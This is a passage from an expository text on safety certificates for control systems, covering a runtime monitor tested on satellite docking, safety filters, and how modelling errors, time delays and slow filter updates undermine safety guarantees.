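Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. For comparison, they gave four certificate networks to SEEV, a tool that verifies the whole state space in advance. SEEV proved the two smallest valid in 50 and 253 seconds. It refuted one with 16 layers of 16 units in 6 seconds, and timed out after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor found violations in both of the larger networks, including the one on which SEEV timed out. The table shows the monitor's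 results for the 16-layer network on 323 runs from random starts.

| Lookahead | Runs with a failed check | Time per step, runs that passed | Time per step, runs that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s | 5 | 3.1 ms | 6.5 ms |
| 8 s | 31 | 3.3 ms | 5.7 ms |
| 12 s | 68 | 3.7 ms | 6.5 ms |
| 16 s | 124 | 4.1 ms | 10.4 ms |
| 20 s | 181 | 4.4 ms | 8.9 ms |

A failed check means the certificate is wrong somewhere in the lookahead region, but the satellite might still have stayed in its safe region. With a lookahead of 20 seconds, the monitor would have interrupted 56% of the runs, perhaps many of them needlessly. With 4 seconds, it would have interrupted fewer than 2%, but the fail-safe would have had much less time to act. The check times are averages, whereas the guarantee requires every check to finish within the interval.

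With a proof in advance, the operator knows before launch that the system will stay safe. The monitor covers only the next few seconds. After that, safety depends on the fail-safe, which needs its own proof that it works from any state where the alarm may sound. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may react too late if the system is already near the edge of the certified set. The barrier condition also depends on the input, and the monitor has no access to the input the controller will choose. If the check shows only that some permitted input satisfies the condition, the controller still has to pick such an input, for instance with the help of a safety filter.

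### When the model is wrong

Like the earlier proofs, filters and monitors assume that the equations are right, disturbances stay within the stated bound, and the measured state is the true one. Small errors in these assumptions matter for the robot at the wall because, at 5 m/s, the braking-distance filter may let it wait until it is 2.5 m away before braking fully.

| What is wrong | Speed at the wall |
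| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 2.2 m/s |
| Sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m | 2.2 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.2 s late | 3.2 m/s |

An engineer who knows the size of these errors can account for them in h. To tolerate all of them together, the robot would have to start braking at about 4.6 m.

Time delay can destroy a safety guarantee. Orosz and Ames take their example dx/dt = −x + x³, which is safe between −1 and 1, and make the −x term depend on the state τ time units earlier. Once τ exceeds about 1.16, the set of starting states that still settle at zero begins to shrink, and above π/2 ≈ 1.57 it disappears. They derive a safety condition for systems with delay, which must cover the state's recent history as well as its present value. They found this condition hard to check even for their example.

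A safety filter can also fail if it corrects the input too rarely. Suppose a robot's input u is its velocity, and the filter requires u ≥ −20p, where p is the distance to a wall in metres. One metre from the wall, the robot may move towards it at 20 m/s. If the filter updates the input only every 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at that speed would travel 2 m before the next correction, so it hits the wall.

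An oversimplified model can also make safety look easier than it is. Kim criticises work that proves a theorem for general systems but demonstrates it on a modelled robot that can change its velocity instantly. Such a robot can always stay safe by stopping. In his simulations, a crude rule that only kept the predicted next position clear of obstacles never failed on this kind of model. When the robot had inertia, a version of the rule that looked two steps ahead led to collisions in 87% to 93% of runs.

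There is little evidence from hardware. The researchers blamed the few crashes in the drone flights described in the previous section on batteries and tracking cameras. Such crashes would be expected if the proof is sound but its assumptions sometimes fail. However, the researchers did not systematically vary those assumptions in the flights.

A monitor could catch some of these errors by comparing each new measurement with the region it predicted earlier. A measurement outside that region would mean that the model, the disturbance bound or the sensor is wrong. The comparison would miss wrong sensor readings that fall inside the region. The algorithm of Henzinger and colleagues doesn't make this comparison.
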